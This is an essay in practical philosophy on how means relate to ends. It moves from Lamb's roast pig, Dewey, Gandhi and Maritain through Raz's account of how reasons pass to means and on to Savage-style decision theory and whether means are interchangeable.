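*A Dissertation upon Roast Pig* tells a story that Lamb claimed to have from a Chinese manuscript. People eat their meat raw until a swineherd's son named Bo-bo sets fire to the family cottage, killing nine piglets. He touches one, burns his fingers, licks them and tastes crackling. After that, the cottage burns down whenever the sow has a litter. The authorities put Bo-bo and his father on trial, but the jurors taste the roast pig presented as evidence and acquit them. Within days the judge's town house is on fire. Pigs and fuel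 become expensive, the insurance offices shut, and people build flimsier and flimsier houses. Eventually a sage discovers that a pig can be cooked without burning down a house, and somebody makes a crude gridiron.

Dewey observed that if ends had value apart from their means, there would be nothing absurd about the villagers burning houses to roast pork. They got the pork they wanted, and their method is ridiculous only when compared with less destructive ways of getting it.

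This is a fair point against anyone who judges an action only by whether it achieves its immediate aim. But a person who separates ends from means can easily explain the joke by saying that a house is worth more than a dinner, and the gridiron provides the dinner and spares the house. This explanation even requires the separation, because if pork from a burning house and pork from a gridiron were different ends, the sage would have invented a new dish instead of a less destructive way of cooking the old one.

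Lamb did mention a change of method that affects the dish. His ancestors used to boil their pigs, which he thought a sad waste of the skin, since boiled pig has no crackling. Roasting makes crackling because dry heat crisps the skin, and a gridiron can supply that heat as well as a burning house can.

Bruce Nissen's *John Dewey on Means and Ends* (1977) raised several objections to Dewey's theory. The simplest is that some means never become part of their ends. Builders leave the bricks in a wall, for example, but take the scaffolding away. In *Art as Experience* (1934), Dewey had already contrasted merely preliminary means with those that remain in the result, as tones remain in music. The contrast is a good one, but accepting it means accepting that the continuum doesn't bring every means into its end.

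Nissen also denied that the relation between means and ends is symmetrical, or that people always prize the two equally. A patient who wants a sound tooth puts up with the drilling, but she would gladly do without it if a painless treatment worked as well, and she wouldn't accept more drilling and no sound tooth. Dewey was right that an end in one connection can be a means in another, but that doesn't make the relation symmetrical. Motherhood isn't symmetrical either, even though a woman can be one person's mother and another person's daughter.

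In Nissen's view, Dewey also confused a goal with the plan for achieving it. Suppose a traveller's goal is to reach the island by Monday and her plan is to catch the nine o'clock ferry. If the company cancels the ferry, her plan is useless but her goal is unaffected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this objection some support, reporting that Dewey used "desire" to mean something close to what other people call an intention or a plan. Plans consist largely of means, but that gives no reason to think that the traveller's goal included taking the ferry.

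Nissen's last complaint was that Dewey came close to the utopian claim that means necessarily resemble their ends. Dewey's theory didn't require that claim, since he held in *Means and Ends* that only consequences can justify means. Firefighters sometimes burn a strip of forest to stop a larger fire, and a consequentialist can approve of this without finding any likeness between burning trees and saving them. Dewey's theory would imply resemblance only with the added premise that a means always leaves something of its own character in the result.

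### Finding out what one wants

Dewey's examples mostly concern people who change their ends after seeing the consequences. *A phenomenological argument against instrumentalism* (2022), an article in the *European Journal of Philosophy*, argues that an end can change while the agent is still thinking about how to achieve it. It opposes the theory that good practical reasoning need only find suitable means to ends the agent already has. Defenders of that theory usually answer an apparent exception by splitting it into episodes and saying that the end stays the same within each one. According to the article, this won't work when the agent considers an exemplary means, because the example can change her concept of the end within a single episode.

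Suppose a woman wants to comfort a friend whose husband has died. She thinks of flowers, then a letter, then remembers a neighbour who, after another funeral, came round every evening for a week and did the washing-up. As she considers doing the same, her idea of comfort changes. She had been looking for the right thing to say, and now she thinks of comforting someone as relieving them of some of their burden.

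A defender of the simpler theory could say that the woman first worked out what comfort was and then looked for a means. That seems artificial, since she learned what comfort was by thinking about the washing-up. He could instead say that she had the same end throughout and has learned something about what achieves it. This is harder to dismiss, because she might say herself that this was what she had wanted to do all along.

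Even if the article is right, she need not use the exemplary means herself. Having learned from the neighbour, she could cook for her friend or take the children to school. The argument applies best to ends that people understand only roughly in advance, such as comforting, hospitality or a fair settlement. Someone who wants a plank in two pieces is unlikely to understand that end more deeply after seeing a beautifully made saw.

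O'Connell (2024), in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, argues for a dependence in the other direction, in which an agent's view of why an end is worth pursuing helps determine what counts as a means to it. Many philosophers assume that this view makes no difference. Suppose a man wants to visit his father, and he knocks and stays for two minutes. That hardly counts as a way of doing what he wants if he is going because his father is lonely, but it may be enough if he only promised his sister to check that the heating was on.

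An opponent could include the reason in the end and say that the first man wants to relieve his father's loneliness. Whether a two-minute visit will do that is again a question of fact. This description seems fine to me, though it supports O'Connell's point that we can't say what the means are until we know what the man wanted. Several kinds of visit might still relieve the loneliness equally well.

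### Gandhi's seed

The idea that means shape ends has had its greatest influence in politics. *Indian Home Rule* (Gandhi, 1910) is written as a conversation between an editor, who speaks for Gandhi, and a reader impatient to be rid of the British. The reader argues that Indians may use force because the English used it to get what they wanted in their own country. The editor answers that nobody gets a rose by planting a weed, because a means is related to its end as a seed is to a tree.

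The comparison could support several claims, and Gandhi's other examples don't all support the same one. He said that a person who tries to cross the ocean in a cart will soon be at the bottom. This is true, but it shows only that a means must be able to bring about its end, and any seaworthy ship would meet that requirement.

The example of the watch is more interesting. If I want your watch, I can fight you for it, buy it or beg you for it, and it will then be stolen property, my own property or a gift. Gandhi called these "three different results from three different means". In one way the result is the same, since the watch keeps the same time on my wrist. In another way it must differ, because nobody can acquire stolen property as a gift. If I only want to know when my train leaves, I may not care about the difference. If I want a watch that is rightfully mine, theft can't get me one.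 (Decision theorists can allow for this by describing an outcome together with the way it came about, which they call a comprehensive outcome.)

Elsewhere Gandhi made a causal claim, that what rulers grant out of fear lasts only as long as the fear does. He pointed to the proclamation that followed the Indian revolt of 1857, which lost its effect once peace had returned, and to the thief who would go back to stealing if he no longer feared punishment. Historians could look for exceptions, and Gandhi himself supplied an awkward one. He accepted that the English had won greater voting power by violence in 1833, and he didn't suggest that they had since lost it. He said that real rights come from performing one's duty, and that the English had gained the vote without becoming fit to use it. That may be so, but this answer replaces the end the reader was asking about with a more demanding one.

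Gandhi moves between fact and principle in the same way in his story about a robber. A householder who raises an armed band against the robber provokes him into attacking the whole neighbourhood. A householder who leaves his doors open and takes pity on him eventually gets his goods back, and the robber reforms. Gandhi admitted that not every robber would respond like this, and claimed that love is stronger than arms in most cases, if not in all. Yet he also concluded that "only fair means can produce fair results". He later dropped the qualification. In a saying from 1924, collected in *Means and Ends*, he held that people realise a goal in exact proportion to their means, without exception. He also said that year that experience had convinced him that violence never produces permanent good. Experience can show that violence usually fails, but it can't rule out exceptions in advance. The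 United States, for example, won its independence in a war and has kept it for about two and a half centuries.

Gandhi's claim is most convincing when the end is home rule as he understood it, which required more than replacing English officials with Indian ones. He predicted that if the extremists drove the English out by force, they would expect everyone to obey their laws in turn. What he called passive resistance meant refusing to obey an unjust law and accepting the penalty. He remembered some villagers who began to leave their village when their prince gave an offensive order, until he apologised and withdrew it. People who can do this already govern themselves to some extent. Without this ability, they can at best replace one ruler with another. "Any other rule is foreign rule," he wrote. Passive resistance is then part of home rule, as a bar is part of a sonata, and no army could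 give home rule to people who were unable to resist.

This makes the connection between means and end secure, but less useful as an argument against the reader, who wanted the English gone. Violence might achieve that, so Gandhi had to persuade him to want something else, and he spent much of the book trying. Gandhi also thought people should attend to means because they have some control over what they do and none over how it turns out. This reason doesn't depend on any special fit between means and ends, so a person could accept it while believing that unfair means often succeed.

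The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain took up the same problem and admired Gandhi, but did not share his rejection of force. Lund-Molfese, in *Maritain's Contribution to the Development of the Magisterium on Means*, quotes his demand for means "truly bearing on them the stamp and imprint of their end". Maritain also described means as the end itself coming into existence. He used a distinction that Aquinas had applied to the axe, between an instrument's own action and its action in the service of something higher. For Maritain, a political struggle considered in itself aims at victory, but when it is considered as an instrument of the spirit, what matters is how people fight it. Losing without having lied or betrayed anyone is then a kind of victory.

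That last claim is hard to dispute if the end is to remain truthful and just, because a lie defeats that end as soon as someone tells it. The claim has much less force if the end is to repeal a law. Maritain's argument about democracy falls in between. He thought that a democracy aims at justice and freedom, so using means that destroy them would be suicidal. A government that convicts innocent people to protect the justice system has already failed at part of its aim. But a curfew also restricts freedom, and a city that imposes one during a riot may be freer a week later than it would otherwise have been.

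Lund-Molfese concludes that no one can achieve an intrinsically good end by intrinsically evil means. I think this confuses what a person is permitted to do with what will work. Suppose a mother defrauds a bank and spends the money on an operation for her daughter. If the operation succeeds, the daughter recovers even though the fraud may be wrong.

Maritain's position was less strict than his metaphors suggest. He criticised Gandhi for having "no sense of state", had no patience with people who gave up voting because politics was corrupt, and allowed that war could be just under certain conditions. Since war hardly resembles peace, he can't have meant that every means must resemble its end. He seems to have meant that some means are forbidden, and that among the rest one should prefer those closest in spirit to the end. This moral ranking presupposes that more than one means might work.

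### Ends that leave the means out

It usually helps to ask whether someone who didn't know how the end came about could still tell that it had. A guest can tell that the pork has crackling without knowing what the cook burned, and a harbourmaster can see that the traveller is on the island. But nobody can tell from the outcome alone that a contest was fair, that a watch was a gift or that a patient consented. The same is true of playing a sonata and of governing oneself in Gandhi's sense. Ends of this sort are common and include much of what people care about most in friendship and politics.

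Most such ends rule out some means but still leave a choice among others. A chess player who wants to win fairly can't bribe her opponent, but she can open with whichever pawn she likes.

A defender of inseparability could extend it to every case by writing the means into the end, but then no one could compare two means to the same end. The traveller would want either to arrive by ferry or to arrive by plane. These would be different ends, so she could not ask which was the better way to get to the island, or be told that the plane was more reliable. People make such comparisons all the time and are often right, as Lamb's sage was about the gridiron.

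The extension also has no natural stopping point. Playing the notes is part of playing the sonata, but the pianist first has to get to the concert hall. If every means were part of its end, her taxi ride would be part of the performance, and she would be playing a different piece if she walked there instead.

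## What reason requires when several means would do

A pianist due to play at eight can get to the concert hall on time by taxi or on foot. She has a reason to play, so she presumably has a reason to get to the hall. It is less obvious whether she has a reason to take the taxi, a reason to walk, or only a reason to do one or the other. Philosophers say that reasons transmit from ends to means, meaning that a reason to achieve an end gives rise to a reason to take the means. They disagree about which means this covers and how strong the resulting reason is.

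### Getting to Oxford

Joseph Raz (2005) proposed what he called the facilitative principle in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*. If someone has an undefeated reason to do something, meaning one that no competing reason defeats, she has reason to carry out "any one (but only one)" of the plans open to her that would make it possible. For example, if Raz has such a reason to be in Oxford, he has reason to drive, take the train, take the bus or beg a lift from a friend, but no reason to do all four.

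The reason for taking a step comes from the plan it belongs to. Filling the car with petrol is sensible for someone who is going to drive but pointless for someone who is going by train. The reasons for different plans can also differ in strength, since each plan has its own drawbacks and attractions. Even a duty to achieve an end may give only a reason to take a particular means. Someone with a duty to be in Oxford by noon has a reason, but not a duty, to buy a train ticket, because he might get there some other way.

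Raz imagines choosing among three films when he can see only one. All three are worth seeing, but A and B are better than C, and neither A nor B is better than the other. He has reason to buy a ticket for A and reason to buy a ticket for B, but no reason to buy both or to buy one for C. Once he buys a ticket for A, he has a better case for seeing A than B.

### Four difficult cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests six simpler principles of transmission, three for necessary means and three for sufficient means. In each group, the most demanding principle is that if a person ought to achieve the end, she ought to take the means. The next is that she has as strong a reason for the means as for the end, and the weakest is that she has some reason for the means. Each of the six faces at least one awkward case.

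Suppose a woman ought to take a job in Alaska. She can fly there or travel free on a merchant ship, and flying would cost more than she would earn. Either journey would get her there, but it is false that she ought to fly. She may still have some reason to fly that the fare outweighs.

The philosopher John Broome described a case in which it is hard to accept that a person has some reason to take each available means to an end. A hungry man could stop feeling hungry by eating the lunch in front of him or by killing himself. Broome thought it plain that the man's hunger gives him no reason to kill himself. In a reply to his critics, *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz held that it might give him a very weak one, since strong reasons against an action do not show that there are none for it. He suggested that Broome's verdict is less obvious if the man's only reason to stay alive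 is to water a flower that will soon die anyway. Other philosophers say that such a reason sounds odd because people rarely mention a reason when far stronger ones outweigh it.

Whoever is right, lunch and suicide are equally certain to end the hunger. Suicide is a terrible choice because of its other effects.

The second difficulty is that a means to one part of an end can ruin the rest. In an example by Ryan Millsap, Kenny has reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. He must therefore bake a loaf, and one way to do that is to bake a giant one. If reasons pass from the display to the loaf and then from the loaf to the giant loaf, Kenny has a reason to bake the giant loaf, even though it would use all the flour and leave none for the cake. Raz's emphasis on whole plans helps, because no plan that includes the giant loaf will also produce a cake. But it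 helps only if we don't also apply the principle separately to baking a loaf.

Millsap also showed that someone who applies both kinds of principle in turn can derive a reason to do anything. Suppose a woman has reason to phone her mother. She can't do so without making it true that she either phones her mother or eats the curtains, and eating the curtains would be enough to make that true. So she has a reason to eat the curtains. The sensible response is probably to deny that "phoning her mother or eating the curtains" is a means to phoning anyone, since it follows from her phoning but does nothing to bring the call about.

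The third case concerns means that are unlikely to succeed. An editor has asked Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and he ought to review it. To do so he must accept the commission, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that he would almost certainly write the review if he accepted. Accepting is necessary for both men, yet Dispatch seems to have more reason to accept. Raz's principle allows for this, because Raz required a plan to have a reasonable chance of success.

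Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who devised the example in 1986, concluded that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought to decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter has pointed out that Procrastinate then can't do everything he ought to do, which is a serious drawback for a theory. One can avoid this by holding that Procrastinate ought to write the review and therefore ought to accept. Much of this dispute seems to be about whether a person may plan around his own future laziness as if it were outside his control.

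Sufficient means avoid this problem, since they secure the end if taken, but they can be superfluous. A doctor is about to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. She could also give him a second drug, which would at first neutralise the first and then combine with it to form a third drug that relieves the pain. The second drug would be part of the cause of the patient's relief, yet the doctor seems to have no reason to give it, because the patient would recover just as well without it. If she had a weak reason that was outweighed by the trouble of giving the second drug, then giving it would be worthwhile when the trouble was small enough, but it never is.

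This is a problem for anyone who thinks that suitability by itself recommends a means. The second drug is causally suitable, but the doctor has no use for it. Raz's "only one" suggests that this is because she already has a plan that works, and a reason for an alternative plan lapses once she is carrying out the first.

### When declining a means is incoherent

A person's intentions and beliefs can also clash, whatever she has reason to do. Raz imagined a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, and says she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is worth buying. Philosophers call this means-end incoherence. Roughly, a person is incoherent in this way if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend that means.

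Reason requires an agent who intends an end to take a particular means if she believes it is the only one. A woman who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there can refuse to fly without being incoherent, because she may be planning to go by sea. She would be incoherent if she believed that flying was the only way to get there, refused to fly and still intended to go.

The agent must also believe that *intending* the means is necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may know that she can't do it without causing pain. She doesn't have to intend the pain, since it will come anyway, but she does have to intend to use her instruments, because the tooth won't come out otherwise.

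Reason may also allow an agent to delay settling on a means. Raz had arranged to visit a friend in Covent Garden and could go by underground, bus or taxi, or on foot. The visit was two hours away, no route took more than an hour, and he saw nothing irrational in not yet having decided how to go. He thought the same could be true of a smoker who believes that stopping at once is the only way to give up, but who is still working up the resolve to do it.

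One could say that Raz had to intend at least to take one of the four routes. The philosopher Stephen Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, suggests that when several means are possible, no single one is necessary, but doing one or another of them is. Raz denied that a person needs even this general intention before it is time to choose. But once it is time, someone who still intends to make the visit can reject any three of the routes without incoherence, but not all four.

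Even when only one means is left, coherence doesn't require a person to take it. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If coherence required him to intend the killing, his ambition would be enough to make murder something he ought to intend. Many philosophers therefore hold that coherence only rules out intending an end while not intending the means one believes necessary for it. The ruler can and should meet this requirement by giving up his intention to stay in power.

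The requirement of coherence leaves the choice among adequate means to other considerations, such as price, comfort, risk and decency. A stricter requirement would be to take the *best* means. Finlay asks by what standard, since one means may be the easiest, another the most likely to succeed and a third the most morally acceptable. Efficiency is the most plausible answer, but agents have more than one end, and their other ends already give them reason not to waste money or effort.

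Finlay concedes that it may be irrational to choose an inferior means for no good reason. Suppose the traveller bound for the island flies on a calm day, although she likes boats and would rather have saved money by taking one. She has spent her money foolishly, but she has still pursued her end of reaching the island.

Sometimes two means are equally good. If a shopper ought to take a can of beans and there are two equally good cans on the shelf, there is no particular can she ought to take, and she can pick either. Some philosophers think that once she intends to take the left can, that intention gives her a reason to take it rather than the right one. Others deny that intentions create such reasons. On either view, nothing about the can itself makes it the right one to take.

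### Is there a separate rule about means?

Raz denied that means-end coherence is a distinct requirement of practical reason, although many philosophers regard it as the least controversial one. He thought that reasons to take the means to an end come from whatever makes the end worth pursuing. In one of his examples, Annabel cares only about her career, and feeding her two-year-old isn't one of her ends, but she still has a reason to buy food. Deciding to kill someone, on the other hand, doesn't give a person a reason to buy poison.

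Raz agreed that people who neglect the means to their ends are often irrational. He saw this as a failure of general capacities, which can also fail when people adopt ends. A teacher who cares about teaching well may be too weak-willed to write detailed comments on her students' essays. Another may believe he ought to care about teaching well but be too weak-willed to start caring. Raz thought both teachers fall short of the same standard, although only the first neglects a means to an end she has.

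David Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, replied that this is a reason to widen the idea of instrumental rationality rather than call it a myth. It could cover every case in which people fail to follow their own advice, including advice about which ends to adopt. He compared this with the difference between a valid argument, whose conclusion follows from its premises, and a sound one, whose premises are also true. People can check whether someone is following her own advice without settling whether the advice is good, and they tend to agree more about the first question.

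Raz replied that this is "just playing with words". If the same standards apply throughout practical life, calling them all instrumental adds nothing. He also objected that a ditherer hasn't made up his mind, so he has given himself no advice to ignore. This objection is good for dithering but weaker for the teacher who knows that he ought to care. The disagreement is partly about what to call the fault, since Sobel and Raz agree that something goes wrong in such cases and that the fault doesn't depend on whether the end is worthwhile.

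Sobel's example of a party shows that the fault depends little on the end. You decide to go even though you think going would be crazy, and anyone who goes should bring beer. If you forget the beer, you seem to have made a practical mistake, even though you see no value in the end it would have served. Raz could explain this as a lapse in the capacities that make someone an effective agent.

For Raz, a means can suit an end perfectly and still have nothing to recommend it, as with a murderer's poison. When the end is worthwhile, it gives us a reason to adopt a means that suits it, and each plan's other merits affect how strong the reason to adopt it is. Sobel's account allows us to criticize someone who neglects the means to a worthless end, but it doesn't help us choose between beer and wine for a party if either would do.

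Finlay takes his scepticism from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that we use reason to discover truths and that it never commands us to do anything. Finlay argues that a genuine norm must be possible to break and reasonable to impose. He thinks it is unreasonable to require people either to pursue the means to whatever they desire or to give up the desire. Someone may value world peace and believe that only slaughtering half the world's population could bring it about. They should obviously not do that, but it would be unreasonable to demand that they stop valuing peace.

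The requirement becomes reasonable when it concerns what people intend, but Finlay thinks nobody can then break it. He argues that anyone who intends an end already intends to do whatever they believe it requires. A woman who intends to spot her kitten in the dark, and believes she must turn on the light to do so, intends to turn on the light. Apparent exceptions involve a change of mind or a convenient lapse of attention. A smoker who has resolved never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette has dropped his resolution, at least for the moment, or has told himself that this one doesn't count.

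Raz thought feelings of conflict and guilt could show that a person still has an end he is failing to pursue. Finlay answers that people can feel guilty about things they merely wish for or think they ought to have willed. Finlay's view is persuasive for simple actions in the present. Raz nearly agreed that someone who doesn't reach for the glass on his desk can't have the end of drinking from it now. Finlay's view is less persuasive for a long project such as writing a book, where a person may neglect the work for months and it is hard to say whether he still intends to finish.

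Finlay keeps an ordinary "ought" that is relative to an end. Someone watching a crime documentary might say that the murderer should have used a gun. She means that a gun would have served his purpose better; she isn't endorsing murder or claiming that reason commanded him to use a gun. In remarks like this, fit with the end is all that recommends the means. But such an "ought" has authority only for people who care about the end, and it can leave other means open. We can sensibly tell someone that if she wants to get to Oxford, she ought to take the train, but she may also take the bus.

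Alistair Macleod, in *Instrumental Rationality and the Instrumental Doctrine*, argues that a means can't be rational unless its end is rational. He begins with intermediate ends, which people pursue only for the sake of something further. Suppose a man fetches a ladder to climb onto his roof, and he wants to be on the roof only to mend a leak that is actually in the bathroom pipes. If climbing onto the roof makes no sense as a way of stopping the leak, it is odd to insist that fetching the ladder is still rational. Macleod thinks that even people who refuse to judge ultimate ends must accept this connection for intermediate ends, and he challenges them to explain why it should not hold for ultimate ends too.

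Macleod also asks whether a sadistic dentist's techniques for hurting his patients are rational just because they cause pain efficiently. The philosopher Robert Nozick had held that everyone accepts the instrumental account of rationality and that people disagree only about whether it needs supplementing. Macleod answers that a theory of rational ends would change the account as well as add to it, because an efficient strategy would be rational only if it served a rational end.

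One can avoid Macleod's conclusion by separating two judgments, that the dentist's techniques are well chosen for his purpose and that he has no good reason to use them. Both are true, and "rational" could express either. Macleod's condition does show that suiting an end isn't enough to justify a means. But several means to the same rational end all meet the condition equally, so it can't settle which to use.

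Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* rejects the separate rule for a different reason. Sylvan argues that most of what philosophers call taking means is something else. When someone builds a toy house for fun, laying the blocks is part of building it, and buying them is a precondition. Sylvan uses "means" more narrowly than usual, so neither counts as one. That leaves the use of tools, which Sylvan treats as one case of responding to things in the way that fits them. Someone who thinks of an object as a toaster thinks of it as being for toasting, so it makes sense for them to put bread in it, much as it makes sense to admire what one believes is admirable.

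This gives fit a more independent role, because the toaster's function helps explain why some ways of using it are sensible and others are not. But the reason to use a toaster for bread is that it toasts, and a grill does that too. Someone who wants toast and has both can reasonably choose the grill because it holds six slices, or because the toaster is at the back of the cupboard.

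## How decision theory makes means interchangeable

Decision theory describes each option only by what would happen if a person took it, which gives mathematical form to the ordinary thought that a grill will do as well as a toaster. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people think decision theory contains, or simply is, a theory of instrumental rationality. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, call it a minimal account of rationality because it leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Decision theory can seem to prove that the choice of means doesn't matter if the result is the same, but whether it does depends largely on how much the description of the result includes.

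### Savage's omelette

The best-known version of the theory comes from Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954. It uses states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence, which most later writers call an outcome, is "anything that may happen to the person". Savage's examples include money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God.

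He explained acts with the example of a man finishing an omelette that his wife has started. She has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl will give him a six-egg omelette if it is good and ruin the other five eggs if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first will give him a six-egg omelette if it is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, but he will have a saucer to wash either way. Throwing it away will give him a five-egg omelette and waste the sixth egg if it is good.

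Savage saw no point in counting two acts as different if they would have the same consequences in every state. He therefore defined an act *a* as a function that assigns to each state *s* a consequence *a*(*s*), which is what happens if the person does *a* when *s* is the true state. Breaking the egg into the bowl is just the function that assigns a six-egg omelette to "good" and no omelette to "rotten".

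Suppose the man could crack the egg with a knife or on the rim of the bowl. If the choice changes nothing in the table of consequences, the two ways of cracking it are one act under Savage's definition, before anyone compares them or calculates anything.

The definition also covers sequences of steps. If the omelette fails, the man will have to find something else for breakfast, so Savage would replace the single act of breaking the egg into the bowl with several alternatives, such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast if the omelette fails. The person chooses a whole plan, as in Raz's account of the different ways to get to Oxford. Savage admitted that nobody could plan a whole life this way, or even a picnic. People have to use what he called small worlds, which leave out many distinctions, and he could give no complete rules for choosing them.

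### The ferry, the plane and two airlines

To rank acts, the theory uses a probability *P*(*s*) for each state and a utility *u* for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the person wants that outcome. The expected utility of an act is

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*a*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over all the states, so that each outcome's utility counts in proportion to its probability. Savage did not suppose that people carry these numbers in their heads. He proposed postulates about preferences, and showed that anyone who satisfies them all chooses as if she were maximising expected utility.

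The traveller faces two possible states, a calm sea with probability 0.9 and a storm with probability 0.1. If arriving has utility 1 and not arriving has utility 0, the plane has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. The ferry has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so she should fly.

On this description, she should fly even if storms are extremely rare. This follows from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. He imagined a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election and would also buy it if the Democrats won, so he buys it without waiting for the result. Savage took this to imply that when two acts have the same outcome in some state, that state gives no reason to prefer either. The ferry and the plane both get the traveller to the island when the sea is calm, so only the storm matters, and in a storm the plane is better. This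 would be a strange conclusion about someone who loves boats, but the table leaves out any such preference.

Now suppose two airlines fly to the island, and both arrive in either kind of weather. They score the same, and would still do so if the traveller changed her utilities or probabilities, because they are the same function. Two ferries could tie without being the same function. Suppose one can't sail in a strong north wind, the other can't in a strong south wind, and each wind has a probability of 0.1. Both ferries score 0.9, but a forecast of north winds would break the tie.

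Even flying with either of the two airlines is the same act only in a world whose states describe only the weather. If one airline's pilots might go on strike, the traveller can include the strike in the states, and flying with one airline becomes a different act from flying with the other. Savage thought that using a larger world did no harm in principle, though a smaller one is often simpler. So whether two means count as the same act depends on which possibilities somebody chose to include.

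### Arriving by sea

The traveller may care how she gets there. Suppose she dislikes flying, so arriving by sea is worth 1 to her, arriving by air is worth 0.85, and being stranded is still worth 0.

| | Calm sea (0.9) | Storm (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | arrives by sea: 1 | stranded: 0 | 0.9 |
| Plane | arrives by air: 0.85 | arrives by air: 0.85 | 0.85 |

The ferry now comes out ahead, although it is no more reliable than before and the formula hasn't changed. Reliability still matters to the traveller, since she should fly if the chance of a calm sea falls below 0.85. If she disliked flying a little less, so that arriving by air was worth 0.9, the ferry and the plane would tie and be interchangeable for her.

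The economist Amartya Sen contrasted comprehensive outcomes like these with culmination outcomes, which leave out how the result came about. The traveller's presence on the island on Monday is a culmination outcome. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argued that people's preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. The traveller might be content if her employer put her on the plane, but not want to be the one who decided to fly. Savage's definition of a consequence is broad enough to include such details, since coming by sea and having chosen to fly are both things that may happen to a person.

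Sen's other point was that people often have to choose before they have finished making up their minds. This matters for interchangeability because being unable to rank two means is different from finding them equally good. Savage suggested, as a rough test, that if a person is indifferent between two acts, adding even a tiny bonus to one should make her prefer it. A traveller who can't weigh an afternoon on deck against the risk of missing a wedding may still be undecided after the ferry company takes a pound off the fare. She hasn't ranked the two journeys, but they aren't interchangeable to her either. Savage considered allowing such gaps in a person's preferences, but guessed that doing so would be unproductive. His theory requires a person either to prefer one of any two acts or to be indifferent between them.

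Comprehensive outcomes also fit awkwardly with Savage's mathematics. His proof uses preferences about every way of assigning outcomes to states, including constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. With the simple outcomes, taking the plane is a constant act, because it gets the traveller to the island whatever the weather. With the detailed ones, there must also be an act that gets her there by sea in every state, even when storms prevent any ship from sailing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention that some people consider such nonsensical acts the main problem with the approach. Later work has reduced the difficulty. According to the encyclopedia, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu obtained essentially Savage's result in 2018 with only two constant acts. But in its original form, at least, the theory works best with outcomes that could come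 about in any state, and these tend to leave out how the person achieved them.

### Reginald relies on his wits

If the way of reaching a result can be part of the outcome, almost any choice can be made to look efficient. The philosopher and artist Adrian Piper thought this made the idea of maximising utility empty. In *Rationality and the structure of the self*, Piper (2013) imagined Reginald, a mole assigned to obstruct the work of a local government office as much as possible. He decides to flood the office with useless paperwork. He could print the forms himself and hope that his staff will use them, but persuading his superiors that the forms are needed would be more effective.

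Reginald knows that he would argue better if he prepared. If he improvises, he will probably forget some of his points and deliver the others with less polish. But he finds rehearsing too boring, so he improvises anyway. Piper saw nothing irrational in this. Reginald has a long-term aim of sabotaging the office, but he also cares about excitement and his personal style, and reason doesn't require him to sacrifice them for efficiency.

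An efficiency expert might answer that Reginald is being efficient after all, because improvising is an efficient way to avoid boredom. Piper asked how, in that case, Reginald efficiently achieves the further end of relying on his native wit. The expert can only reply that he does so by relying on it. This reply confuses causing an end with redescribing an action. Flooding an office with forms causes delays, and some ways of causing delays work better than others. But relying on one's wit doesn't cause one to rely on one's wit, because the "end" is only another description of the action. In that sense, every action is trivially efficient. Piper quoted the economist D. M. Winch, who defined utility as whatever the consumer tries to maximise and said that this truism "cannot be false".

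Piper's objection is decisive against the expert, but expected utility theory has more definite implications. Suppose that Reginald has a 0.8 chance of persuading his superiors if he rehearses and a 0.6 chance if he improvises. Persuading them is worth 1 to him, failing is worth 0, and the boredom of rehearsing reduces his utility by 0.3. Rehearsing then has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and improvising has 0.6, so he should improvise. But these utilities also imply that he should rehearse if improvising had only a 0.4 chance of success. If he refuses even then, he wasn't maximising the utilities we gave him. If the expert responds to every such refusal by increasing the penalty for boredom until the theory fits Reginald's choice, Piper's complaint applies again.

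The theory has content because a person's utilities have to stay the same from one choice to another. The philosopher John Broome argued that this requirement isn't enough if the descriptions of the outcomes can change.

### Maurice and the mountains

Broome's argument concerns transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Transitivity follows from Savage's postulate that a person's preferences put acts in order. Savage said that whenever he caught himself preferring *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, he felt as uncomfortable as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and that he had no difficulty reversing one of the three preferences.

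Some apparent violations of transitivity are harmless. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes a case of Sen's in which a guest chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for her host. She takes a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when offered a large apple and a small one, she politely takes the small one. Her preferences seem circular, but taking the large apple and leaving the host a small one is a different outcome from taking it and leaving the host an orange. The circle disappears once the outcomes include politeness.

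Broome's character Maurice offers a similar defence. He would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he doesn't want to look like a coward. He says that staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down mountaineering are different outcomes. He ranks the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second, which is a consistent order.

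But anyone could say this about any circle of preferences. If we label each outcome with the alternative the person turned down, Maurice's three choices have six outcomes, each appearing in only one choice. Transitivity links two preferences through a shared outcome, so it can't link any of these. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem.

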